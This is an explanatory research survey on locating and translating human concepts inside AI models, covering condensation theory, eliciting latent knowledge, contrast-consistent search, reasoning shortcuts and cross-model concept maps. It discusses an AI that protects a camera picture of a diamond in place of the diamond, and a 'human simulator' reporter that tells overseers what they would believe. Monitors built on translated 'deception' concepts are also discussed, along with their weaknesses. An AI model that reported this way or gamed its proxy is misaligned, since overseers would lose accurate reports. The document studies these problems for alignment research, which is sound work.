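Under the theory, a concept can also have no match in another agent's model. If someone believes in a green circle that is always hidden behind a blue one, no recording shows whether the green circle is in an even-numbered cell. That variable isn't redundant, so the theory doesn't guarantee that anyone else's model contains it.

Pointing at the right concept remains difficult, even with several sources of evidence. Suppose X₁ is a video of the vault and X₂ is the reading of a scale under the diamond. If thieves fool the camera but not the scale, the two observations conflict, which helps to distinguish "the diamond is in the vault" from "the camera shows a diamond". But if this happens only once in a million cases, knowing whether one claim is true leaves at most about 0.00002 bits of uncertainty about the other. With any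 realistic tolerance for error, the two would count as the same concept, and an AI could end up protecting the picture instead of the diamond.

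## Condensation: concepts as a way of filing information for later questions

The natural latent over two recordings of the ten-cell world is the complete state, which combines blue velocity with the locations of all the circles. Someone who wants to point at velocity alone needs a reason to divide the state there. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, from a 2025 paper, provides one. A good division lets people answer later questions while reading as little as possible.

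### Compression and condensation

Ordinary compression minimizes the number of bits needed to store everything together. Suppose each day is sunny, cloudy or rainy with equal probability, and someone records the weather in bits. Writing 0, 10 or 11 for each day takes an average of 1.67 bits per day. Five days have 3⁵ = 243 possible records and eight bits have 256 possible values, so a code that covers five days at once takes only 1.6 bits per day. But looking up Tuesday's weather then requires reading all eight bits, since no particular bit is about Tuesday.

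Demski's review of the theory, *Condensation* (2025), explains the alternative with an information desk. The clerks have a set of notebooks, each tagged with one or more questions. A guest asks all their questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The notebooks are judged only by the total amount of text fetched, and less is better. Shelf space and the work of figuring out the answer don't count.

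Suppose one notebook covers fluid mechanics, another covers population dynamics, and both subjects use differential equations. If each notebook has its own chapter on differential equations, the clerk has to fetch two copies of the chapter when a guest asks about both subjects. It's better to keep one copy of the chapter in a third notebook tagged with both subjects.

### The formal setup

The questions correspond to variables X₁, …, Xₙ, called givens, whose joint probability distribution is known. Eisenstat avoids calling them observations, because dividing observations into variables already imposes a conceptual scheme. Demski thinks of them as questions someone cares about.

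The notebooks correspond to latent variables. Each latent L_A contributes to a set of givens A, called its scope. A latent that contributes to every given is a "top" latent, and one that contributes to a single given is a "bottom" latent. The latents that contribute to Xᵢ must together determine Xᵢ exactly.

If someone asks about a set Q of givens, the cost is

cost(Q) = Σ H(L_A | all latents whose scopes strictly contain A)

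where the sum includes every scope A that overlaps Q. Eisenstat calls this the conditioned score. It uses conditional entropies because anyone who fetches L_A also fetches the latents whose scopes contain A, so L_A doesn't need to repeat their contents. His simple score uses the plain entropies H(L_A) instead.

The latents fetched for Q determine the answers, so no filing can cost less than the joint entropy H(X_Q). Any excess is the sum of two non-negative parts:

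- the uncertainty about the fetched latents that remains for someone who already knows the answers
- the dependence between the fetched latents that the latents with larger scopes don't explain.

A perfect condensation has no excess for any set of questions. Any single given in a latent's scope is then enough to recover that latent, and latents depend on one another only through latents with larger scopes. The filing is also optimal no matter how often people ask each question.

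### Three variables that share one bit

Let S, P₁, P₂ and P₃ be independent fair bits, and let Xᵢ = (S, Pᵢ). Each given has two bits, but the three givens together contain only four bits of information. These are the costs of four ways to file them, in bits:

| Filing | Any one given | X₂ and X₃ | X₁ and X₂ | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S with scope {1, 2, 3}, each Pᵢ with scope {i} | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
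| S with scope {2, 3}, P₂ and P₃ separate, X₁ stored whole | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Each Xᵢ stored whole with scope {i} | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| All four bits in one latent with scope {1, 2, 3} | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Minimum possible | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The first filing is perfect. The second separates out the shared bit but gives it the wrong scope, so anyone who asks about X₁ along with another given variable reads S twice. The last filing is as compressed as possible, but someone who wants only X₁ has to read two bits unrelated to it.

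### How far two filings must agree

Suppose Alice and Bob both have perfect condensations of the same givens, with the same probabilities. For any scope A, take all the latents whose scope is A or contains A. Eisenstat proves that Alice's collection of these latents is a function of Bob's, and vice versa.

The proof idea for the scope {1, 2} uses the result that a redundant variable is a function of any mediator:

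1. Alice's latents at or above {1, 2} can be recovered from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.
2. Bob's latents that contribute to X₁ determine X₁, so they determine Alice's collection. The same is true of his latents that contribute to X₂.
3. These two groups of Bob's latents are independent given the latents that belong to both groups, which are exactly his latents at or above {1, 2}.
4. Alice's collection is therefore a function of Bob's latents at or above {1, 2}.

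Adding the other givens one at a time extends this to larger scopes. The argument requires only that Bob's latents are independent, not that he could recover them from a single given.

Real filings will cost somewhat more than the minimum. If Alice's and Bob's are both within ε bits of it for every set of questions, the same steps with approximate inequalities give

H(Alice's latents at or above A | Bob's latents at or above A) ≤ (2n − 1)ε

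where n is the number of givens in A. With three givens and an error of 0.01 bits, the bound is 0.05 bits. With 1,000 givens, it is almost 20 bits, which could be more than the whole concept contains. Eisenstat's general result, the objectivity theorem, is more flexible. One can compare Alice's latents with a slightly larger collection of Bob's, which helps if he filed some of the same information under a neighbouring scope.

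Even the exact theorem doesn't determine every individual latent. Suppose the givens are three photographs of a bicycle, two from Monday and one from Tuesday. Each shows whether the bicycle is red or blue and whether the day was sunny or rainy. A perfect condensation has the bicycle's colour with scope {1, 2, 3}, Monday's weather with scope {1, 2}, and Tuesday's weather with scope {3}. But instead of Monday's weather, Bob could store a bit that is 1 if Monday was sunny and the bicycle is red, or if Monday was rainy and the bicycle is blue. Anyone who fetches this bit also fetches the colour, so they can work out the weather, and the conditioned score is the same.

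The theorem guarantees that Alice and Bob share "colour" and the pair "colour and Monday's weather", but not that they share "Monday's weather" by itself. The simple score sometimes distinguishes the two filings. If 90% of days are sunny and the colours are equally common, Monday's weather has an entropy of 0.47 bits, while Bob's odd bit has an entropy of 1. If sunny and rainy days are equally common, the simple scores are equal too.

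### When one given isn't enough

Requiring a single given to reveal every latent that contributes to it is a strong condition. Eisenstat's *Research directions in condensation* (2026) relaxes it with "almost perfect condensation", in which a latent only has to be recoverable from a large enough group of the givens in its scope. Almost perfect condensation also limits the number of latents and still requires them to be approximately independent conditional on the latents with larger scopes.

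For example, suppose someone draws dice with random biases from a bag, and each given variable is the sum of two rolls from different dice. You can learn very little about either die from one sum, but you can estimate the biases quite precisely from many. If every die contributes to enough sums, and no two dice contribute to nearly the same set of sums, the biases form an almost perfect condensation.

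Eisenstat calls two latents well separated if their scopes differ by enough givens. If Alice's and Bob's latents are all well separated, each of Alice's should correspond to one of Bob's. If only Alice's are, each of hers should correspond to a group of his. Even if neither person's latents are well separated, each latent in one filing should be determined by a small set of latents in the other. Eisenstat thinks these results can be proved, but he describes them informally and wants less artificial examples than the dice.

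Many ordinary concepts may not be well separated. In a picture of a tree, one latent might describe the tree's approximate shape and another a branch. If the tree is much larger than the branch, someone can infer its overall shape without looking at the branch. But if the branch is a large part of the tree, the two latents are hard to separate.

A random walk has a similar problem. Alice might record the walk's position halfway through, then at the middle of each half, and so on. Bob might divide the walk at different times. Both choices are valid. Their latents don't match one to one, but a few of Bob's positions give a good estimate of each of Alice's. For a pointer, this would mean that a single human concept can correspond to a small group of variables in the AI.

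### Local relevance

Demski likes the theory mainly because it rewards what he calls local relevance, meaning that retrieving a small part of the information is enough to answer a typical question. For example, a minus sign shows that a number is negative, and the date of birth on an identity card reveals someone's age. By contrast, judging the mood at a party means combining many cues, and a neural network often spreads the information about a concept over a whole vector of activations.

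A short description doesn't have to have this property. Demski points out that the shortest program that outputs some data could just as well be an incomprehensible mess as something like the elegant scientific theory that people who study such programs often imagine. He sees condensation as an attempt to add the constraints that would rule out the mess.

He has reservations about condensation as a model of thinking. It ignores how much computation it takes to use the notebooks, so a way of filing can count as perfect even if working out the answers would take a billion years. It also isn't obvious why a mind should fetch every notebook with a matching tag, since it could use the top notebook to decide what to fetch next.

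### One notebook per question

A commenter under Demski's review worried that the best way to file information might be one notebook per question, which would make condensation a poor theory of latent variables. The reply was that this typically isn't the best way, and that working through examples usually recovers the latent variables one would want. Another commenter insisted that one notebook per question is always "perfect".

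The example with the shared bit shows that the second commenter is wrong on the narrow point. With one notebook per given, answering someone who asks about all three takes 6 bits, and the minimum is 4. The commenter would be right if guests could ask about only one given at a time, because each notebook takes exactly the minimum of 2 bits.

Demski himself raises a stronger form of the objection. "What are the capitals of France and Germany?" could count as a single, more complicated question with its own notebook. If the clerk can go straight to that notebook, the best policy is to write a separate notebook for every combination of questions, and the shared concepts disappear. The three givens would then require seven notebooks totaling 19 bits, compared with 4 bits in the perfect filing. Twenty givens would require more than a million notebooks.

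Demski therefore suggests penalizing storage as well as retrieval. Penalizing only storage would compress everything together, while penalizing only retrieval would give every answer its own notebook. He hopes that balancing the two would give a theory of abstraction similar to condensation, but nobody seems to have worked it out. For now, condensation depends on a rule about tags whose main justification is that it leads to good results.

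### Comparison with natural latents

With only two givens, the theories are almost the same. Putting a natural latent at the top and each given at the bottom produces a condensation, and the extra bits it requires come from the latent's errors in mediation and redundancy. For example, X₁ can be the top latent for the two fair bits that agree 90% of the time. Answering a question about X₂ alone then takes 0.469 bits more than necessary, which equals X₁'s redundancy error as a natural latent.

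With more givens, condensation can describe information that only some of them share:

| Givens | Natural latent over all of them | Perfect condensation |
|---|---|---|
| Three givens that share one bit | The shared bit | The shared bit and three private bits |
| Three photographs of a bicycle | None | Colour at the top, with weather below it |
| Two bits that agree 90% of the time | None that is exact | None |
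| What someone says, what they believe, and whether they are honest | None | None |

In the second row, there is no natural latent over all the photographs. It would have to include Monday's weather to make Monday's two photographs independent of each other, but Monday's weather can't be recovered from Tuesday's photograph. One could still find a natural latent over Monday's photographs alone, but it would combine colour and weather.

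In the last row, suppose someone believes yes or no, answers yes or no, and is honest half the time, independently of what they believe. Knowing one of these three facts doesn't help you predict another, but knowing any two determines the third. Each fact contains one bit, so all three together should take 2 bits. Because no two of them share any information, a perfect condensation could have only bottom latents, and these would take 3 bits, so no perfect condensation exists. If people are mostly honest, what they say and what they believe overlap more, but there is still no perfect condensation. This is a serious gap for alignment, since concepts like honesty depend on how several things relate to one another.

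The guarantee in *Natural Latents* covers a single latent. Condensation extends it to many collections of latents, one for each scope. Condensation also includes the private information in the bottom latents, which natural latents leave out.

Both theories require Alice and Bob to use the same givens with the same probabilities, so the counterexample about tiny mixtures applies to condensation as well. The choice of givens also strongly affects which concepts come out. In the ten-cell world, suppose X₁ is a full recording, X₂ is a recording through a filter that hides red, and X₃ is a meter that shows only the blue pair's direction at the start. Condensation then puts blue velocity at the top, blue location in the scope {1, 2}, and red location at the bottom. But if X₂ has no filter and the meter instead shows whether the blue pair is moving right while the red circle is in an even-numbered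 cell, that arbitrary combination gets its own latent.

According to Demski, Eisenstat considers Wentworth's theory too objective and would prefer one in which agents can share concepts even if no single way of representing the world is correct. The mathematics of condensation doesn't yet reflect this preference, because whenever a perfect condensation exists, the givens determine the combined information in the latents at or above each scope. However, agents with different interests can choose different givens.

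### A first test on language models

Eisenstat's paper contains no algorithm for finding a good condensation. In April 2026, another researcher wrote a program that scores candidate concepts and tried it on small language models, including GPT-2 small. The givens were the positions in short passages of text. The candidates were directions in the models' activations, taken from sparse autoencoders, from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which activations vary most, or chosen at random. The program turned each direction into a yes-or-no concept and assigned that concept to the positions correlated with it.

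On artificial data with seven known concepts, the sparse autoencoder achieved 86% of the improvement that the true concepts gave over storing every position separately. On the opening words of children's stories, it scored better than PCA, which scored better than random directions. Its best feature recognized the phrase "once upon a time there was a", which is informative about every position in the passage.

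PCA did better than the autoencoder on a task where GPT-2 had to recognize that the first word of a list had come up again. The word came from a pool of 50, so the shared concept had 50 possible values. The autoencoder used a separate feature for each of a few words, and each feature was active about 2% of the time. Four such features carry less than 0.6 bits in total, while four independent features active 20% of the time carry 2.9. The theory calls for a single concept, but the autoencoder split it into many features with the same scope.

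The experiment also showed why a feature's scope can't be determined from its effects on the output. A model that predicts text from left to right learns the topic from the first word. Deleting its "topic" feature worsens its predictions of later words but can't affect its prediction of the first, so judging scope by these effects would wrongly leave the first word out. The second filing of the shared bit has the same error.

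These results suggest that the score is a reasonable way to compare methods of extracting concepts. They don't test the theorem. Testing it would require checking whether two filings with good scores contain the same concepts, and sparse autoencoders trained from different random seeds would be an obvious place to start. Paulo and Belrose found that such autoencoders share fewer than half of their features, but this doesn't contradict the theorem, because nobody has shown that either set of features is close to the best possible score.

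### Condensation and the seven requirements

| Requirement | What condensation provides | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Carrier | A random variable with a scope; concepts combine when a question needs several of them | A way to represent roles, such as who overrules whom |
| Reading | In the perfect case, a function that computes a concept from any given in its scope | An algorithm for finding concepts in activations |
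| Changing | Nothing | Any account of interventions |
| Sameness | Uniqueness of all the latents at or above a scope, taken together | Uniqueness of each latent |
| Translation | A guarantee for agents who file the same givens well | A way to match givens between agents |
| Reference | A link to the chosen questions | A link from those questions to the world |
| Tolerance | Bounds for filings that cost slightly more than the minimum | Bounds for agents with different probabilities |

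Condensation handles the diamond in the vault somewhat better than natural latents do, because a filing has to reproduce every given exactly. If "the diamond is in the vault" and "the camera shows a diamond" are both givens, the filing must record the one case in a million where they differ. But the score barely affects where that exception is filed, because something so rare carries almost no information. More importantly, "the diamond is in the vault" can be a given only if the person and the AI already mean the same thing by it, which is what the pointer was supposed to establish.

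## Matching a human concept to a variable in the model

Natural latents and condensation can guarantee that a matching function exists, but someone who wants to point at a concept in a real network also has to find that function. They usually have only a limited set of examples, and several variables in the network may fit all of them.

### When every observation is available

*Translating between Latent Spaces* solves the easiest case, in which someone can run both models on every possible history of observations. For each history o, they write down the second model's state M₂(o) next to the concept value that f₁ reads from the first model's state M₁(o):

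f₂(M₂(o)) = f₁(M₁(o))

The finished list is the concept identifier for the second model. If M₂ is invertible, meaning that different histories always lead to different states, the list agrees with the formula from the third section:

f₂(z) = f₁(M₁(M₂⁻¹(z)))

Invertibility is a strong assumption because the second model's state has to preserve everything the model has ever observed. The ten-cell world allows this, since its rules are deterministic and each complete state determines all the earlier ones. People are far from meeting this condition, because nobody could reconstruct every sight and sound of their life from their current beliefs. Sutter and colleagues showed that transformers almost surely meet the condition before training if one ignores rounding, but recovering the input from the state can still be very hard.

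The formula's assumption is stronger than necessary. The function f₂ exists as long as any two histories that lead to the same state in the second model also give the concept the same value. A model whose state doesn't record yesterday's weather can still have an exact match for "the diamond is in the vault". Checking this condition requires knowing the concept's value in every history. The post also leaves open what to do when each model is better than the other at some predictions, which is the usual situation for a person and an AI.

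In *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025) ask how to verify a match. They call a translation sound if the same objects satisfy a sentence before and after translation. For example, "red" can be soundly translated into Latin as "rubrum" but not as "unum" ("one"), even if some red objects are also ones. They then compare two routes from an input to a conclusion: running the model and translating its answer into human terms, or translating the input into human terms and letting a person draw the conclusion. The match is complete if both routes agree for every input.

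Checking every input is infeasible even for small problems. An image with 100 pixels, each black or white, has 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible versions. If ten yes-or-no concepts carry all the information relevant to the task, it is enough to check their 1,024 combinations. But this requires having already found the ten concepts and translated them correctly.

### Shoe height and brightness

A direction found from very few examples can change more than the intended concept. In the clothing experiment, the sprint team used a single pair of shoe images to find a direction for "shoe height", but in the larger of its two autoencoders this direction also changed brightness. Both autoencoders had 20 latent dimensions, but the smaller one usually used only 5 and the larger one 10.

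The team tried to remove the side effect with Gram–Schmidt orthogonalization. This takes a vector v_h for height and a vector v_b for brightness, and subtracts from one the part that lies along the other:

v_h − ((v_h · v_b) / (v_b · v_b)) v_b

The result is perpendicular to v_b. This didn't work, partly because different ways of making a shoe brighter led to different vectors. In the larger network, moving along the brightness vector even made the shoe taller than moving along the height vector did.

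One possible reason is that the two example images differed only by two white pixels on top of the shoe, which made the shoe taller but also made the picture brighter, so the pair fits both concepts. Another is that the decoder isn't linear, so perpendicular directions in its latent space don't necessarily have independent effects on the picture. A commenter suggested mixing the two vectors in different proportions and looking for the mixture that leaves brightness unchanged. That might have worked in the part of the latent space near one shoe, with a person judging each picture. A better set of examples would include taller shoes with the same total brightness, but choosing them requires knowing which two concepts the network might confuse.

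### Two reporters that fit the same labels

The same ambiguity is much more serious when the people who provide the labels can be wrong. It is the central difficulty in eliciting latent knowledge, a problem from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in which a reporter has to use an AI's internal state to report whether a diamond is still in its vault.

A simplified version has two bits. Let d be 1 if the AI's state represents the diamond as being in the vault, and let v be 1 if it represents the video as showing a diamond. The people who write the labels see only the video. Here are two training cases:

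| Case | d | v | Human label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quiet night | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| A theft in plain view | 0 | 0 | No |

A reporter that returns d gets both cases right, and so does one that returns v. ARC calls the first a direct translator, because it translates what the AI knows, and the second a human simulator, because it predicts what a person would believe. The functions "d and v" and "d or v" also fit, so 4 of the 16 yes-or-no functions of two bits agree with the labels.

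Now a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, so d is 0 and v is 1. The direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes". Adding this case to the training set favours the human simulator, because people who watch the video will label it "yes". Suppose the set also includes a night when the diamond is safe but the camera fails, and people label the blank screen "no". The only function that fits all four labels is then v, so with complete data and these labellers, training is certain to favour the human simulator, which is the wrong reporter.

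Labels from someone who has opened the vault would single out d instead. These labels are worth collecting where possible, but people want such a reporter mainly for situations they can't check.

Training could perhaps favour simple reporters, since reading off what the AI knows might take less computation than simulating a person. ARC considered this but noted that if the AI represents the vault in terms very different from human ones, translating its knowledge may take more computation than predicting a person's answer. Favouring simplicity also doesn't help in the two-bit example, because d and v are equally simple.

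### Searching for a concept by its logical shape

Human mistakes would matter less if one could find the AI's knowledge without labels. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduces a method for this called contrast-consistent search (CCS). CCS looks for a direction in activation space that fits a logical property of truth, which is that "yes" and "no" can't both be the correct answer to a clear question.

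For each question, they write two texts, x⁺ with the answer "yes" and x⁻ with the answer "no". They run both through the model and normalize the activations of the "yes" texts and the "no" texts separately, by subtracting each group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Without this step, the probe could simply detect which answer the text contains. They then train a probe that returns a probability p for each text by minimizing

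[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is needed because a probe that always returns 0.5 would also make the first term zero. If the probe gives 0.9 to "yes" and 0.2 to "no", the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while a probe that gives 0.5 to both has a loss of 0.25.

The loss has no term for truth. Replacing p with 1 − p turns a perfect probe for truth into a perfect probe for falsehood, so someone still has to work out which end of the direction means "true", which takes only one bit of information. The larger risk is that the direction might have nothing to do with truth.

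Hänni, writing for a team that included June Ku and Alex Mennen, generalized the idea. One writes down the relations that a set of concepts ought to satisfy, turns them into a loss, and searches the model for features with a low loss. This resembles Ramsification, a technique in philosophy in which one interprets a theory's unfamiliar terms in whatever way makes its statements as true as possible. For example, given "Electrons have charge" and "Electrons cause lightning", one looks for meanings of "electron" and "charge" that make both sentences true. Some convoluted meanings will also do this, so Hänni suggests considering only features that a trained model has learned.

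The framework covers many concepts that matter to alignment. One could search for beliefs by requiring a feature to satisfy the rules of logic or probability. To locate a planning process, one could look for a quantity that equals the highest value among the options the model evaluates. Finding that quantity might help someone retarget the model's search. Hänni's team hadn't run these experiments when the post appeared.

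For preferences, the relations are too weak to identify the concept. The utility U of a gamble that gives A with probability q and B otherwise should satisfy

U(gamble) = q U(A) + (1 − q) U(B)

But Hänni notes that the expectation of any random variable satisfies the same equation. If A is ten apples and B is none, an even gamble between them yields five apples on average, whether or not the model cares about apples. Finding the model's utilities would therefore require something else, such as prompts that make its preferences especially prominent.

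Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that CCS has a similar problem. A probe could track any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions a cat, by returning 1 for x⁺ and 0 for x⁻ when the question has the property, and the reverse when it doesn't. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero. There are 2²⁰⁰ ways to assign yes or no to 200 questions, and each gives a loss of zero.

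A linear probe can't compute most of these assignments, so in practice the result depends on what is easy to read from the activations. Farquhar and colleagues found experimental settings in which unsupervised methods picked out a prominent feature other than knowledge. They expect future methods to have the same problem, especially in separating the model's knowledge from a simulated character's beliefs. The two reporters differ in much the same way, since a person watching the video is one such character.

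*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) extends the normalization step by sorting the activations into clusters and normalizing each one separately, so that it can also remove prominent features other than the "yes" or "no". For instance, if half the questions mention a cat, normalizing the two halves separately would make that difference less useful to the probe. The method seems less promising against a simulated character whose beliefs mostly agree with the model's own, because the activations might not form separate clusters.

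By 2026, researchers had better ways to examine a candidate direction, such as Tiwari and colleagues' interventions on the features near a truthfulness probe and Gurnee and colleagues' J-lens. These methods provide evidence about what a direction does, but none of them removes the ambiguity that Farquhar and colleagues proved, because other features also satisfy the conditions placed on a concept.

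### Right answers from the wrong concepts

Researchers in neuro-symbolic AI study this ambiguity in a setting where they can count the wrong matches. In a neuro-symbolic system, a neural network extracts named concepts from an input, and fixed logical rules turn the concepts into an answer. Developers usually train the network only on the final answers. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) reviews reasoning shortcuts, in which the system gives the right answers even though the concepts don't mean what their names suggest.

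Their main example is a car that must stop if it sees a pedestrian or a red light. The network still makes every decision correctly if it swaps the two concepts, or if its "red light" variable responds to both pedestrians and red lights. More or cleaner data wouldn't fix this, because these networks give the right answer in every possible situation.

The harm appears when someone reuses the concepts. Suppose an ambulance may drive through a red light in an emergency as long as no pedestrian is in the way. A network that reports a pedestrian as a red light would then let the ambulance drive on. Even before anyone reuses the concepts, the network would give misleading explanations, such as that it stopped "because of a red light" on a road without one.

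In formal terms, the network is a function f from inputs to concepts, and the rules are a function β from concepts to answers. If f* is the correct concept extractor, training on answers requires only that

β(f(x)) = β(f*(x))

for every training input x. If β gives the same answer for two different combinations of concepts, f can confuse them without any penalty. Here, three combinations lead to "stop": a pedestrian, a red light, or both. The network can send each of them to any of the three, which gives 3³ = 27 mappings with perfect answers, and only one of these is correct. With the rule "answer = 2C₁ + C₂" instead, the four combinations of two yes-or-no concepts give 0, 1, 2 and 3, so correct answers require correct concepts.

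Adding up handwritten digits is another standard example. Suppose the training set contains just two pairs of images, 4 and 5 with the label 9, and 3 and 2 with the label 5. The network assigns a value from 0 to 9 to each kind of digit. It could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, since 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5. Additional labels reduce the number of mappings that fit:

| Labels for the two pairs | Mappings that fit | Mappings that keep all four digits distinct |
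|---|---|---|
| Sum | 60 | 36 |
| Sum, and whether the first digit is larger | 15 | 9 |
| Sum and product | 4 | 4 |
| Sum, product, and whether the first digit is larger | 1 | 1 |

(Marconato and colleagues write that the sum and product leave only the correct mapping. But reading 4 as 5 and 5 as 4 also gives a sum of 9 and a product of 20.)

More varied examples can replace additional kinds of label. If the training set also contains 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8, sums are the only labels needed. The first new example forces the network to read 5 correctly, and the remaining sums then determine the other digits.

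A language model doesn't come with named variables or fixed rules, so these counts don't apply to it directly. But a researcher who labels an internal variable "pedestrian" because it helps explain the model's correct decisions could make the same mistake. Marconato and colleagues describe a partial check that needs no concept labels. The check is to train several networks to high accuracy on the answers and compare their concepts. If the concepts for "pedestrian" and "red light" differ between networks but those for "green light" match, the first two are suspect. A match is weaker evidence than a difference, because all the networks may have learned the same shortcut.

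### When relabelling repairs the match

If the network has only swapped "pedestrian" and "red light", swapping the names afterwards fixes the problem. The same approach works if the network reads each digit as a different wrong number. Someone shows it one labelled image of each digit and writes down a conversion table, with entries such as "3 means 4" and "6 means 5".

Relabelling fails if the network has merged concepts. Suppose it reads both 2 and 5 as 4, reads 3 as 1, and reads 4 as 5. The sums are still correct, since 5 + 4 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5. But a value of 4 can now mean either 2 or 5, and no table can recover which digit was in the picture. Of the 60 mappings that fit the sums, 24 merge digits.

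Of the 27 mappings in the driving example, 26 are faulty, and swapping the two names repairs only one of them. Another four keep the three "stop" combinations distinct but scramble them, for example by reporting "both" when there is only a pedestrian and "only a pedestrian" when there are both. A table that translates whole combinations would repair these four, but renaming the individual concepts wouldn't. The remaining 21 can't be repaired because they merge combinations.

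According to Marconato and colleagues, renaming individual concepts therefore works only if the network has identified the true concepts up to their order and an invertible change to each one's values. The uniqueness theorems for concepts try to establish this kind of identifiability, which is unlikely to arise by chance. If the network lacks it, an earlier layer may still contain the missing distinction, since the network received the whole image. A researcher would then have to find a new variable in that layer instead of renaming an old one.

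Developers can also try to prevent merging during training. One method requires the network to reconstruct the picture from its concepts, which it can't do well if 2 and 5 share a value. This doesn't prevent mappings that keep the digits distinct, but a conversion table can fix those. Reconstruction is much harder to apply to pictures of real streets, where most of the detail is unrelated to pedestrians or traffic lights.

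### Translating a whole space with shared inputs

Instead of matching one concept at a time, researchers can learn a map F from the new model's activation space to that of a model whose concepts they already know. Any identifier f₁ in the known model then gives one for the new model:

f₂(z) = f₁(F(z))

This replaces the exact function M₁(M₂⁻¹(z)) with a learned approximation.

Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, matched text descriptions to an image model's representations. They ran the same pictures through an ordinary image model and through CLIP, which represents pictures and text in one shared space, and fitted a linear map plus a shift from the ordinary model's space to CLIP's. They could then use phrases like "red food" to search pictures represented by the ordinary model, although nobody had trained that model on text. Mapping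 from CLIP to other models worked less well. A map can't restore information that its starting space has discarded, and they attribute the weaker results mainly to CLIP's smaller number of dimensions.

Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Atlas-Alignment*, apply the idea to language models. Their known space, the Concept Atlas, consists of about 16,000 features from a sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, each with an automatically generated description. They ran 500,000 text sequences through both Gemma and the model they wanted to interpret, and recorded each feature's highest activation in each sequence. If A_c contains the results for the atlas and A_s those for the other model, the best of their methods looks for the matrix T that minimizes

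‖A_s − A_c Tᵀ‖² subject to TTᵀ = I

The condition on T allows rotations and reflections but not stretching. To find a concept, a researcher picks the relevant atlas features, such as those related to secrets and deception. The researcher then uses T to score every feature of the other model by its similarity to those atlas features. Adding the list of scores to that model's activations steers it toward the concept.

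Three sets of results show how well this works:

- **Reading.** Puri and colleagues ranked new texts by how strongly they matched a translated concept, and compared this with the original feature's activity. Across GPT-2 and several Qwen, Ministral and Llama models, a text that activated the original feature ranked above one that didn't in 81 to 86% of comparisons. Average precision, which depends more on the top of the list, was 0.36 to 0.49, compared with 0.046 for a random order.
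- **Locating.** For 454 features in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, they translated a query built from texts about a feature's concept and checked whether that feature came first. The mean of 1/rank was 0.97, where 1 is perfect.
- **Changing.** A language model judged whether steered text expressed the concept. Steering one layer at a time achieved 27 to 55% of the possible increase in Llama, and steering several layers together achieved 85%. Random directions achieved about 2% when applied to several layers.

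Restricting the map to rotations seems important. Ordinary linear regression, which can use any linear map, scored only 0.03 on the test of locating features. This result is a practical counterpart to the problem with causal abstraction, where maps that were too flexible could match almost anything.

The atlas makes it easy to search for "deception" in a new model, but the results need checking before anyone relies on them. An average precision below 0.5 suggests a monitor built on a translated concept would often raise false alarms. Errors in the atlas also carry over to the results. A sparse autoencoder's features depend partly on its random seed, so another atlas might have different entries. The procedure always returns the most similar features, even if the new model lacks the concept.

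### Translation without shared inputs

Nobody can record a person's internal states for half a million texts, so the shared inputs that are easy to collect for two language models can't be collected for a person and a model. A method that needs no paired examples would remove one obstacle. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang et al., 2025) presents such a method for text embeddings, which represent a whole passage as a single vector.

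They took two embedding models and gave each a different set of one million short passages. They then trained a translator, vec2vec, to meet several conditions:

- A second network should be unable to distinguish translated vectors from real ones.
- Translating a vector into the other space and back should return roughly the same vector.
- Translation should preserve the inner products between vectors, so that similar passages stay similar.

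To test it, Jha and colleagues translated a passage's vector and checked whether the closest of 8,192 real vectors belonged to the same passage. With new passages from the same source as the training data, it did in 82 to 100% of cases, depending on the pair of models. Without translation, the success rate was about zero for 14 of the 20 pairs. In the other six, the models shared an architecture, BERT, and even the untranslated vectors almost always matched. Training was unstable, so they ran it several times and kept the best result.

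This is surprisingly strong evidence that different models arrange text in similar ways. The results were less reliable on hospital records, which are unlike the questions and encyclopedia passages in the training data. Some pairs of models still matched every record, but one pair, GTR to E5, matched only 1%, compared with 84% of the ordinary passages. Its translated vectors were about as close to their targets as before, with an average cosine similarity of 0.82 compared with 0.83. The match rate probably fell because hospital records resemble one another, so a vector can be close to the right record and even closer to many wrong ones. A safety monitor would face the same problem if it had to distinguish an honest answer from a deceptive one on the same subject.

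Matching by shape alone also can't tell symmetric concepts apart. Suppose a world contains only the blue pair from the ten-cell example, moving left as often as right. A translator that swaps left and right produces states with the right frequencies, returns to the starting point after a round trip, and preserves every similarity. It would pass every test but reverse the concept of direction. Real text has far fewer perfect symmetries, and the results of Jha and colleagues suggest that it is often irregular enough to find the right match. But a few paired examples would settle cases like this one.

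### Anchoring a concept during training

A developer who controls the training process can decide in advance where a model will represent a concept. In *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, Fraser and Wielopolski (2025) tried to make "red" lie in a direction they chose, using a small autoencoder that compresses colours into four or five dimensions and then reconstructs them.

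Their training method places all internal states on the surface of a sphere and keeps them from clustering too tightly. It then pulls the few states labeled "red" toward the chosen direction. Labels on less than 0.1% of the data were enough. For concepts they might want to delete, they also pushed other states away from the reserved dimensions. This push was strong early in training, when the arrangement was still easy to change, and weaker later.

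If deletion is selective, the network should reconstruct red badly, similar colours somewhat badly, and other colours as well as before. Fraser and Wielopolski compared two versions of their training method and two ways of intervening. In three of the four combinations, similarity to red explained at least 98% of the variation in reconstruction error. In the other, it explained only 37%, so anchoring a concept doesn't ensure that every way of removing it will be selective.

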